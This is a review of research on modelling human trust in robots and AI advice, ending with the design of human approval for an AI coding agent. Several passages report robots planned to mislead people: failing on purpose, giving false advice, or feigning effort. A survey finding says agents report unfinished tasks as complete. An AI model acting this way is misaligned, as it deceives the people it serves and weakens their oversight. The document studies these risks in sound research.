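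A planner that maximised trust began instead with the glass, because an early failure reduces trust less, and then built trust up. Over 10,000 simulated runs for each planner, it averaged −1.65 points, against −1.36 for the planner that maximised team performance. The difference between the policies is real but small, about 0.06 standard deviations of the scores. A person who cleared the whole table herself would have scored zero, which is higher than both averages.

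No participant worked with the robot that failed on purpose. The tactic also depends on treating trust as a single number. Soh and colleagues found that trust carries over less between dissimilar tasks, so a person might decide that the robot is bad with bottles and still let it take the glass. A spoken warning about the glass would be more direct, but this robot arm could not speak.

### Varying how much the machine explains

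Explanations can also change trust. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied a robot's transparency, or how much information it gave with its advice. Participants in an online simulation searched 15 buildings per mission, some with gunmen inside. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot that was right 70 per cent of the time recommended which armour to wear. At low transparency it gave only its finding and recommendation. At medium transparency it added a sensor reading, and at high transparency it also showed seven thermal images.

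Akash and colleagues fitted a POMDP to data from 196 people, treating trust and workload as either high or low. The planner infers trust from whether people follow the advice and workload from how long they take to decide. In the fitted model, people with low trust reject the advice 99.7 per cent of the time and people with high trust accept it 97.9 per cent of the time. Trust in this model is nearly the same as compliance, so the model does little to explain why people comply.

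The task also shows why a planner shouldn't always aim for more trust. When the robot recommends light armour, gunmen are present 30 per cent of the time, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour. A person with no other information would do best to wear heavy armour in every building. The robot's advice would help that person only if its light-armour recommendations were right more than 80 per cent of the time. People can do better with the thermal images, which help them recognise when the robot is wrong.

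The planner chose a level of transparency for each building. When it gave equal weight to good decisions and speed, it never showed the images. When good decisions counted for much more than speed, it showed them to people who were very likely to trust the robot, so that they would check its advice. Akash and colleagues tested three versions in two further studies, with 100 and 97 people. Constant high transparency led to the best decisions, and lower levels led to faster ones. The adaptive versions fell between constant high and constant low transparency in both decision quality and speed.

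This result shows that a designer can adjust the balance between good decisions and speed, but not that estimating trust helps, because showing the images for randomly chosen buildings should also give intermediate results. To show that estimating trust helps, an adaptive version would have to lead to better decisions than a random schedule that took the same time.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users saw an explanation supporting an AI's prediction when their trust in the AI was low, and a counter-explanation with reasons to doubt the prediction when their trust was high. The test of counter-explanations compared these users with others who always or never saw one. Adapting the explanations to trust reduced inappropriate reliance, and decisions became more accurate in almost all settings.

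### Trust calibration as a bandit problem

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a method that uses a contextual bandit and does not model the person's attitude. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees information about the situation before each choice and learns from the results which option works best. Unlike in a POMDP, the choice does not affect the next situation, so the method cannot plan to build trust over time.

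For each case, the algorithm receives the facts, the opinions of the person and the AI, and their joint decision. It estimates the best answer and marks each opinion that agrees with that answer as one to trust. After learning how the case turned out, it updates its estimates. Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration by the "trust calibration distance", the difference between the best possible total reward and the total reward the team earned.

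They applied three algorithms to data from earlier experiments on speed dating, the risk that released defendants would violate the terms of their release, and the diagnosis of bowel growths. They report that rewards rose by 10 to 38 per cent. In the diagnosis data, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one point.

| Source of the diagnosis | Total points out of 8,619 |
|---|---|
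| Doctors alone | 5,229 |
| AI alone | 6,303 |
| Doctors with AI advice | 5,979 |
| Neural-network bandit | 7,858 |
| Linear bandit | 6,887 |
| Decision-tree bandit | 4,380 |

The best algorithm was different in each dataset, and here the doctors alone did better than the worst algorithm. A designer would therefore need earlier data from the same task to choose an algorithm.

The gains may have little to do with trust. If the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, trusting either one leads to the wrong answer, but the distance still includes the error as miscalibrated trust. An algorithm can therefore reduce the distance simply by diagnosing more accurately. The data may also have made this easy, because 21 doctors assessed the same 504 videos, so each growth appears about 17 times. Since the algorithm learns the outcome after each assessment, it may partly recognise growths it has seen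 before, which would not help with a new patient. It also uses the doctors' final decision as an input. No doctor has yet worked with its advice.

### When misleading a person pays

A model that predicts how actions change trust can also be used to find actions that mislead. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round and would rather the other did the work. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot brings two plates in each round and she brings none.

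If she does not know, and assumes the robot's actions show how hard carrying is for it, the robot does better by bringing one plate and then none. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates herself. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, hers falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot gains because its goal differs from hers. Losey and Sadigh see a benign use for this in assistive robots, where a person may benefit from doing more herself.

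A robot can benefit from misleading a person even when they share a goal. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear protective gear. Trust follows the Beta model, with a weight of 10 for correct advice and 20 for wrong advice. The probability that the person follows the advice equals her trust. When she does not follow it, she decides for herself in the "disuse" model and does the opposite in the "reverse psychology" model.

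Suppose her trust is 0.33 and the robot is sure there is a threat. Under reverse psychology, she wears the gear 33 per cent of the time if the robot recommends it and 67 per cent if the robot advises against it. False advice also makes her easier to steer later, because reliable disobedience is as useful to this planner as reliable obedience. With starting counts of 50 and 100, the false advice lowers her trust to 50 / 170 = 0.29, which raises the chance that she does the opposite next time to 71 per cent.

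Lying has no such advantage under disuse. A lie makes no difference if she ignores the advice, and it leads her to the wrong choice if she follows it. But this depends on the robot judging threats better than she does. When Guo and colleagues reversed that assumption, low trust became more valuable to the planner than high trust, as it was for the table-clearing robot that kept dropping the glass.

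Guo and colleagues also tried adding a bonus to the reward for actions that raise trust. The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. The table gives average mission scores for an accurate robot working with a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's assumption and reward | Person does the opposite | Person decides for herself | Final trust |
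|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, mission only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Opposite, with trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Decides for herself, mission only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Without the bonus, a robot that assumes reverse psychology gains 110 points if the assumption is right and loses 98 if it is wrong. To justify the assumption, a designer would need to believe there is close to a 50% chance that a distrustful person will do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but they did not test people with a robot.

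The bonus stops the robot from seeking distrust early on, but at the last site it is far too small to stop the robot from giving false advice to a distrustful person, since wearing the wrong gear loses more than 40 points. A rule that the robot may recommend only what its own estimate supports would prevent this, but it would give worse results with people who really do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The table-clearing robot would need a separate ban on deliberate failure, because failing on purpose involves no recommendation.

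### Raising trust without a computational model

Designers can create trust without equations. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that helped them decipher a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which was either good or bad at finding useful cubes and either attentive or distant. The attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and lowered its head when a cube was useless.

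Students who worked with the attentive but incompetent robot dog reported about as much trust in its abilities as those who worked with a competent one, though with about 20 students per condition, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. When the dog was distant, incompetence lowered trust substantially. The researchers had raised trust in an incompetent robot using only published findings about what makes robots seem caring.

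This only partly answers the charge that steering is a special danger of computational models. A person had to think of the happy dance, and the dog's designers could see its purpose. The table-clearing planner selected deliberate failure by itself once that action was available, and only with people it estimated to be too trusting. However, Guo and colleagues could find their robot's manipulation by inspecting its policy before it interacted with anyone.

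The dog also shows a weakness in rewarding robots for gaining trust. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, trust rises only when advice proves correct, so the bonus in effect rewards correct advice. But a real robot that earned a bonus whenever its estimate of a person's trust rose could earn it by dancing rather than by giving correct advice.

### How researchers test these models

Vinanzi and colleagues found that 55 of the 101 papers in their 2026 review tested their models only in simulation. Another 30 used physical robots, 8 ran online or screen-based studies with people, and 8 combined settings. About half of the papers model a robot's trust in people or other robots, so these figures cover more than planning around human trust.

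If the simulated person follows the same trust model that the planner uses, the simulation cannot show that real people follow it. Guo and colleagues partly address this by testing planners that make the wrong assumption about the person, but both of their simulated people still follow the Beta model.

Most of the papers compare a system that uses trust with the same system without it. Only two, including Xu and Dudek's work on OPTIMo, compare their results with other published methods. Vinanzi and colleagues found no agreed measures or baselines. About a quarter of the papers evaluate their system partly by the trust score their own model computes. A system that uses trust can also easily outperform one that ignores it if the second system is poor, as the short-sighted table-clearing robot was.

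Vinanzi and colleagues also argue that people should know when a robot is monitoring and evaluating them, and that designers should make its assessments open to challenge. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so telling people could change the behaviour that the model predicts. Someone who knows that the robot sometimes drops bottles to lower her trust has less reason to lose trust when it drops one, so the planner would need new data from people who had been told.

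## Models of how people use automated and AI advice

Robots that plan around a person's trust rely on the assumption that trust determines whether she accepts help. Some cognitive psychologists predict similar decisions without a variable for trust. They treat advice as an input to the decision, alongside what the person can see for herself, and try to predict what she decides and how long she takes.

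### Advice in a race between two answers

An evidence accumulation model describes a quick choice as a race between possible answers. Each answer has an accumulator, a running total of the evidence for it, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. As in decision field theory, a higher threshold makes choices slower but more accurate.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) applied such a model to air traffic control. Participants had eight seconds to judge whether two aircraft on crossing paths would later come within five nautical miles of each other. On half the trials, an automated aid recommended "conflict" or "non-conflict".

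In the model, advice can work by excitation, which speeds up the accumulator for the recommended answer, or by inhibition, which slows down the accumulator for the other answer. Suppose the threshold is 80 units, and evidence builds up at 40 units per second for the right answer and 30 for the wrong one. The table shows what happens if advice changes one of these rates by 10.

| Advice | Right answer reaches the threshold after | Wrong answer reaches it after |
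|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |
| Correct, by excitation | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Correct, by inhibition | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Wrong, by excitation | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Wrong, by inhibition | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |

The rates and starting points vary randomly from trial to trial, so the accumulator that is slower on average sometimes finishes first, especially when their average finishing times are close. Correct advice therefore makes people more accurate and wrong advice makes them less accurate, whether the advice works by excitation or inhibition. But excitation makes people faster when the advice is correct, and inhibition makes them slower when it is wrong.

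Strong enough excitation could trigger the recommended answer before the person has looked at the aircraft. Inhibition can't do this, because slowing one accumulator doesn't move the other towards its threshold. The relative strength of excitation and inhibition therefore indicates whether advice informs a decision or could trigger it.

Strickland and colleagues tested 24 people, who each made 2,400 decisions over two sessions. The aid was right 90% of the time, about as accurate as people working without it. The table compares trials with advice to matched trials without advice.

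| Trials | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy without | Time with advice | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

When people answered correctly, correct advice had not made them faster, but wrong advice had slowed them by almost half a second, which is the pattern that inhibition produces. The fitted parameters also support inhibition. Its estimates were about 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 to 3 for excitation, and thresholds hardly changed. People mostly used the advice to suppress the answer it contradicted, and still needed evidence from the screen to decide.

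The model fitted accuracy and response times closely, but Strickland and colleagues checked the fit on the same trials they had used to estimate its parameters. They also tested a version in which the advice gives one answer a head start, and found no support for it. This makes the original model's fit more informative, because a plausible alternative could have done better.

The payment scheme may have encouraged inhibition, because accepting wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting correct advice. In a block of 600 trials, someone who always followed the aid would have gained 540 points and lost 540, for a bonus of zero. Participants did not know the exact weights, but the experimenters had told them that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more.

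How people use an aid's advice also depends on its reliability. In an experiment reported by Loft (2023) in *Automated decision aids*, people treated a 75 per cent reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of a 95 per cent reliable one. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, summarise the findings so far as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better.

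That summary resembles Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, but it concerns actual reliability rather than attitudes. Making an aid more reliable also increases its advantage over the person. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the aid at 90 per cent and making the aircraft harder to judge. If excitation then increased, the aid's advantage over the person would matter, not just its reliability.

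### What a trust variable would add

Participants in the 2021 experiment answered six questions about trust at the end. Their answers did not correlate significantly with how much the aid helped or hurt their performance, but with only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Loft did find that people's trust correlated with how much evidence they accumulated directly from the advice, and suggests that this is one way trust affects decisions. But relying on a good aid and doing well may also lead people to report more trust.

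The accumulation model's excitation and inhibition parameters describe how a person used a particular aid under particular conditions, but they don't predict how she will use another aid before she has tried it. A trust rating collected beforehand might help predict this. To test this, researchers could estimate each person's parameters with one aid, ask how much she trusts a second, and then predict her choices and response times on her first trials with the second aid. The rating would also have to predict her behaviour better than her expectation of how often the second aid will be right does.

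### Reliance inferred from choices alone

Accumulation models need many quick decisions from each person, but much AI advice concerns slower, rarer decisions. Two earlier models need only the choices people make. People often see the AI's answer together with the question, so researchers can't observe what they would have decided by themselves. The model in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) infers this from how people perform without advice.

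The idea can be simplified to one equation:

agreement with advice = agreement without advice + (1 − agreement without advice) × reliance

Suppose a person classifying pictures would choose the AI's answer 60 per cent of the time without seeing it, and chooses it 84 per cent of the time when she sees it. Her reliance is then (0.84 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.6, which means she adopts the AI's answer in 60 per cent of the cases where she would have disagreed. This calculation assumes that she looks at the pictures equally carefully in both conditions. If seeing an answer makes her look less carefully, her own judgement changes too, and the reliance figure combines that change with her adoption of the AI's answers.

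Tejeda and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people answered before they saw the advice, so that the researchers could observe their reliance on it. The strategies the model inferred closely tracked the ones people used. This supports the claim that the model measures reliance, but it does not test whether the model can forecast the choices of new people.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person moves between unobserved levels of trust. As Henrique and Santos describe it, the person's current level determines how likely she is to rely on the AI's recommendation.

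The inference works much like OPTIMo's, but it uses accepted or rejected advice instead of takeovers. Suppose a person follows the AI's advice 90 per cent of the time when her trust is high and 30 per cent when it is low, and that after the AI makes an error, there is a 60 per cent chance her trust is still high. That probability rises to 82 per cent if she follows the next recommendation and falls to 18 per cent if she rejects it.

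Li, Lu and Yin reported that their model predicted people's reliance more accurately than several alternatives. This supports including a state that persists from one decision to the next, but that state may not be trust. Fatigue or a run of difficult cases could also make someone follow the AI for a while and then stop. If people's trust ratings changed when the inferred state did, that would support calling it trust.

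### Beliefs that do not move

Most models of trust assume that every success or failure changes what a person thinks of the machine, at least slightly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares seven models of learning with one that assumes no learning. The data came from 240 people who classified ships with an automated aid and, after each ship, estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct.

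The best model overall was a "two-kernel delta rule". It combines a slow rule and a fast rule, both of the same form as the invented 30 per cent rule. A person reports the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, when she reports the fast one. The table shows an example with learning rates of 3 and 35 per cent and a threshold of 30 points.

| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Report |
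|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Failure | 78 | 52 | 78 |
| Failure | 75 | 34 | 34 |
| Success | 76 | 57 | 76 |

One failure barely changes the report, a second causes a collapse, and one success restores it. No single learning rate can produce this pattern.

But the best model overall was not the best for everyone. Among people whose data clearly favoured one model, the model without learning was best for 7 to 47 per cent, depending on the condition. The share was highest in a condition where reliability fell only from 90 to 70 per cent and later recovered. A Bayesian model that weights old and new events equally, as the Beta model does, was best for at most 9 per cent in any condition.

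Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, examined the lack of change more directly. They reanalysed data from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, in which 240 people each completed ten trials of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

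The original analysis found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by less than Bayes' rule implies. If someone starts at 70 and gives that belief as much weight as ten observations, the rule implies a drop of about six points after one failure.

As with the lag in Lee and Moray's ratings, an average can't show whether everyone revises too little or some people don't revise at all. Suppose the rule calls for a drop of six points after each of two failures. Ines lowers her rating by three points each time. Jonas leaves his unchanged after the first failure and lowers it by six after the second. Both ratings have dropped by half as much as they should, but only Ines revised too little each time.

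Biswas and colleagues therefore asked first whether a rating changed, and then how far it moved if it did. Of the 7,200 ratings, 67.3 per cent were the same as the one before. The table gives regression estimates of how far ratings moved for each point of change that Bayes' rule implied.

| Ratings included | Points moved per point implied |
|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| Without sequences best described by no updating | 0.68 |
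| Only ratings that changed | 0.95 |

The group as a whole looks more like Jonas than like Ines. A more surprising result made the rating more likely to change, and the direction and size of the surprise predicted how it changed.

The last row includes only ratings that moved, so it doesn't show that people follow Bayes' rule whenever they pay attention. Suppose Mira's belief falls by three points after each failure, but she rounds her ratings to the nearest ten. Over ten failures, her rating stays the same seven times and drops by ten points three times. She revises as slowly as Ines, yet most of her ratings don't move and the rest look like overreactions. Biswas and colleagues give the same warning and don't claim to know whether an unchanged rating means an unchanged belief.

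They also looked for the model that best described each person's ten ratings in each task. A model with no updating fit best for 36 per cent of the 656 sequences they could classify, more than any other model in the main comparison. It fit best in all three tasks for 42 people, in one or two tasks for 73, and in none for 125. Not updating is therefore partly a habit of the person, but not simply a personality type. AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and a general tendency to trust automation did not predict it.

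Ten ratings are too few to assign any one person these labels with confidence. When Biswas and colleagues simulated data from the model with no updating, their method correctly identified that model only 60 per cent of the time.

People whose ratings never changed had an average error of about 30 points at both the beginning and end of a task, so initial accuracy does not explain why their ratings stayed the same. Everyone else's average error fell from about 31 points to about 21.

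This is a problem for models that change trust after every event, including Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model. In these data, a Bayesian model of this kind predicted an unchanged rating only 5 per cent of the time. Simply predicting that each person would repeat their last rating would have been exactly right two-thirds of the time. Guo and Yang did not report the error of this simple alternative. However, the ratings measured expected correctness, and trust ratings may behave differently.

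The distinction also affects what a machine should do. A robot that moves bottles first to build trust wastes time if the person doesn't revise her beliefs, but more successes might eventually work if she revises them slowly. To help tell the two apart, an experimenter could let people bet on the AI's next answer and vary the odds. If someone stops betting after two failures while her rating stays at 80, her belief has probably changed and the rating scale didn't register it.

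### Measuring appropriate reliance

A person who often relies on an AI may still rely on it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. In 20 of them, people answered on their own, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

Suppose Karin and Leo each make 100 yes-or-no decisions this way. Each is right 70 times alone, and so is the AI. The last two columns show how often their final answers match the AI's.

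| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Karin matches the AI | Leo matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Karin and Leo each disagree with the AI 40 times at first and switch to its answer in half of those cases, so each ends up agreeing with it 80 times. But Karin switches mostly when the AI is right, while Leo's switches are unrelated to whether it is right. Karin gets 82 decisions right, more than she or the AI would alone. Leo gets 70 right, the same as he would without the advice.

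Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of scoring such results. The traditional view, which ten of the studies used, is based only on the advice and the final answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. The appropriateness view, also used in ten studies, is based on cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. The dominance view, used in the remaining two studies, classifies AI's influence on the final decision as beneficial or detrimental.

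| Measure | Karin | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | 47% | 67% |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | 6% | 14% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |

Karin's over-reliance seems high because it includes the ten cases in which she had reached the same wrong answer before she saw the advice. The AI neither misled nor helped her in those cases. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance differently, as the share of disagreements in which a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. By that definition, Karin's figure is 10 per cent instead of 47. Figures for "over-reliance" from two experiments may therefore not be comparable.

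Two formulas in the same appendix are wrong. The formula for relative self-reliance divides a sum by itself, so everyone scores 1. The formula for weight of advice, which measures how far a numerical estimate moves towards the advice, swaps the numerator and denominator. Someone who moves from 50 to 60 after advice of 90 has moved a quarter of the way and should score 0.25, but the printed formula gives 4.

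Signal detection theory can also separate frequent agreement from good judgement. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compares how often people choose the advised plan when it is right and when it is wrong. From these rates it calculates d′, the ability to tell right options from wrong ones, and c, the bias towards agreeing, which is more negative when the bias is stronger. Karin and Leo are equally biased towards agreeing (both have a c of −0.75), but Karin is better at telling right options from wrong ones (her d′ is 1.66 and Leo's is 0.64).

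Yet someone who gave the same first answers as Leo but ignored the AI would have a d′ of 1.00, higher than his, because her own knowledge leads her to agree with the AI more often when it is right. A high d′ therefore shows that a person chooses well, but she may do so without evaluating the advice well. The appropriateness measures avoid this problem, but they require a first answer, and giving one may make people less willing to change their minds. Tejeda and colleagues' approach could estimate the first answers that are missing when people see the advice from the start.

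None of these measures accounts for what the person could have known, as a fair assessment of reliance must, so they can't distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100, a person is right 70 times, and she can't tell when the AI is wrong. Her best policy is always to follow it, but she would then score zero on relative self-reliance. Strickland and colleagues make a similar point about the word "misuse", which covers following a better judge when it happens to be wrong.

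### Fluent but wrong answers

The measures and models work best when advice is either right or wrong and people soon find out which. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies of reliance use such tasks, but the output of generative AI often has no single correct version. A language model might answer a question about a lease in five paragraphs, one of which misstates the notice period. A tenant may check that paragraph and accept the other four, or accept all five and never discover the mistake. In the second case, a model that counts successes and failures would not count the mistake as a failure and might count the answer as a success.

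How an answer is written can also affect whether people accept it. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which a conversational interface, meant to help people understand AI advice, could increase over-reliance. In the air traffic model, the advice is only "conflict" or "non-conflict". A researcher could measure the effect of wording by estimating separate amounts of excitation for fluent and halting advice, but this would not explain the effect.

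Lee and See's conceptual model suggests several reasons why a reader may trust fluent AI advice. She may reason analogically, treating fluent prose as a sign of expertise because people who explain a subject well often understand it. She may feel at ease or confident as she reads. Or she may reason analytically from the details and be misled because they are specific and consistent with each other.

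Researchers could test these explanations by giving people the same wrong answers in fluent or halting prose, and teaching half of them, with examples, that fluency doesn't indicate how accurate this AI is. If readers treat fluency as a sign of expertise, the lesson should reduce its effect. If fluency works through feeling, the effect should mostly remain after the lesson. If the details persuade readers, removing them should reduce persuasion more than making the prose halting.

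Unlike a model whose only input is whether the advice was right, the conceptual model gives researchers a reason to vary the wording and the details separately, though it does not specify how large these effects are.

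## Designing human approval of an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and rewriting code. An engineer who approves an agent's code must decide many times a day whether to trust it. Most of the code is correct, but the rest also looks correct, and she may not find out which was which for weeks.

In this example, an engineer named Nadia oversees an AI agent. The agent submits each piece of work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared program that take effect only if she approves them. It also stops during its work to ask her permission for single actions, such as running a command. The design has to help her catch faulty changes and dangerous actions even though she doesn't have time to read everything closely.

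### How often people approve without a close look

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 per cent. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because approving 97 requests in 100 is correct if those 97 are harmless.

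The later post reports a more telling experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates come from different people, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who click fastest. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison.

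Independent evidence points the same way but is less dramatic. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so people who check code carefully do not reliably check actions carefully. The results are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

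*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent and no recorded review by a person for 84 per cent. These figures look less alarming when compared with those for people in the same projects.

| In projects with both kinds of author | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
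|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Some review by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Share of human comments that give instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's, but they wrote different kinds of comments. In a quarter of their comments on agents' work, they told an agent what to do next. An engineer may also have read a change on her own screen before it became a pull request, which the record would not include.

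Other findings count against the view that people are simply becoming less careful when they review agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a 2026 study of GitHub projects, found that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell steadily over the study period. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

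Experienced users seem to supervise agents more by watching and stepping in than by approving actions in advance. In Anthropic's usage data, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more, while interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent. The study's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may simply be people changing a default setting to suit themselves. Watching works when an agent drifts off course over ten minutes, but it doesn't give the user time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

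### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret and override their output, and stop them. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. In 2026 the EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. Writing code does not by itself make an agent high-risk, so Article 14 may never bind Nadia's employer, but it is still a reasonable standard for the design.

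Knowing about problems with agents is a weak safeguard if it doesn't change what people do. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70 per cent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is different from knowing about one's own bias, but a training slide about automation bias still probably won't make a reviewer catch more faults. An employer who wants to know whether it does will have to measure how many faults reviewers catch.

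### What the conceptual models ask of the design

Lee and See's chain from information to reliance starts with what the operator can observe, which suggests considering that before choosing a number. Nadia sees a diff, a display of the lines that the agent added and removed. The diff won't show that the agent read a file of passwords along the way. Wu and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of developers log or audit agents' actions. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, though they may just be more careful people. Listing the agent's commands beside the diff would let Nadia inspect its actions too.

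Nadia also needs to see what happens after she approves a change. If a fault surfaces three weeks later and another engineer repairs it, she still counts the change as a success. The system should trace the fault back to the pull request and show it to whoever approved it.

The agent's own summary is a poorer source. In the survey, 41 per cent of developers said they often encounter agents reporting a task as complete when parts are missing or broken. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated checker so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to a bad decision. A design could similarly show Nadia the diff and the test results first, and the summary only after she has formed a view. She might take longer to read the changes without the summary, and a method that helps an automated checker may not help an engineer.

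Other demands also compete for the reviewer's attention. Of the developers surveyed, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the agent's output. Requests for permission add to these demands. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of these requests but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Users probably rejected many of those plans because they didn't want them, not because the plans were dangerous, so the two rates aren't comparable measures of vigilance. But they suggest that people engage with a decision when it is infrequent and they have an opinion about it.

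The last question concerns the agent's purpose and limits. Nadia needs specific information, such as a note that the agent has completed 200 changes to the web pages and none to the payment code. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a corrected spelling and a rewritten login system, so it can't help her tell them apart. The specific note provides what Lee and See would call functional specificity, and it also guards against the transfer of trust between tasks that Soh and colleagues measured.

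The design now has a log, a feedback link, an order of presentation and a label, all based on the conceptual model. The designer can't use that model to work out how many good changes Nadia should see before she may check less carefully, or how many faults should make her check carefully again.

### A trigger based on predicted trust

The Beta model, which tallies successes and failures, can predict trust numerically. With the earlier starting values of 4 and 1, and a weight of 1 for a success and 2 for a failure, Nadia's predicted trust after 500 good changes is 504 / 505 = 0.998.

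The supplier then updates the agent, and from that point 10 per cent of its changes are faulty. If Nadia notices every fault in the next 100 changes, she adds 90 successes and 10 failures:

trust = (504 + 90) / (504 + 90 + 1 + 20) = 594 / 615 = 0.966

If she notices only half, the other five faulty changes count as successes:

trust = (504 + 95) / (504 + 95 + 1 + 10) = 599 / 610 = 0.982

When an agent goes from no faults to one in ten, her trust in it falls by 0.03 in one case and 0.02 in the other. The table separates the two reasons for the small drop.

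| Good changes before the update | Trust at the update | 100 changes later, all faults noticed | Half noticed | None noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.982 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.994 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

The values down each column show the effect of the record, since 10 failures weigh little against 500 successes. The effect of unnoticed faults appears across each row. Each unnoticed fault is counted as a success instead of a failure, so it changes both counts. If engineers noticed faulty code as rarely as the testers refused the dangerous command, the bottom row would give 0.994.

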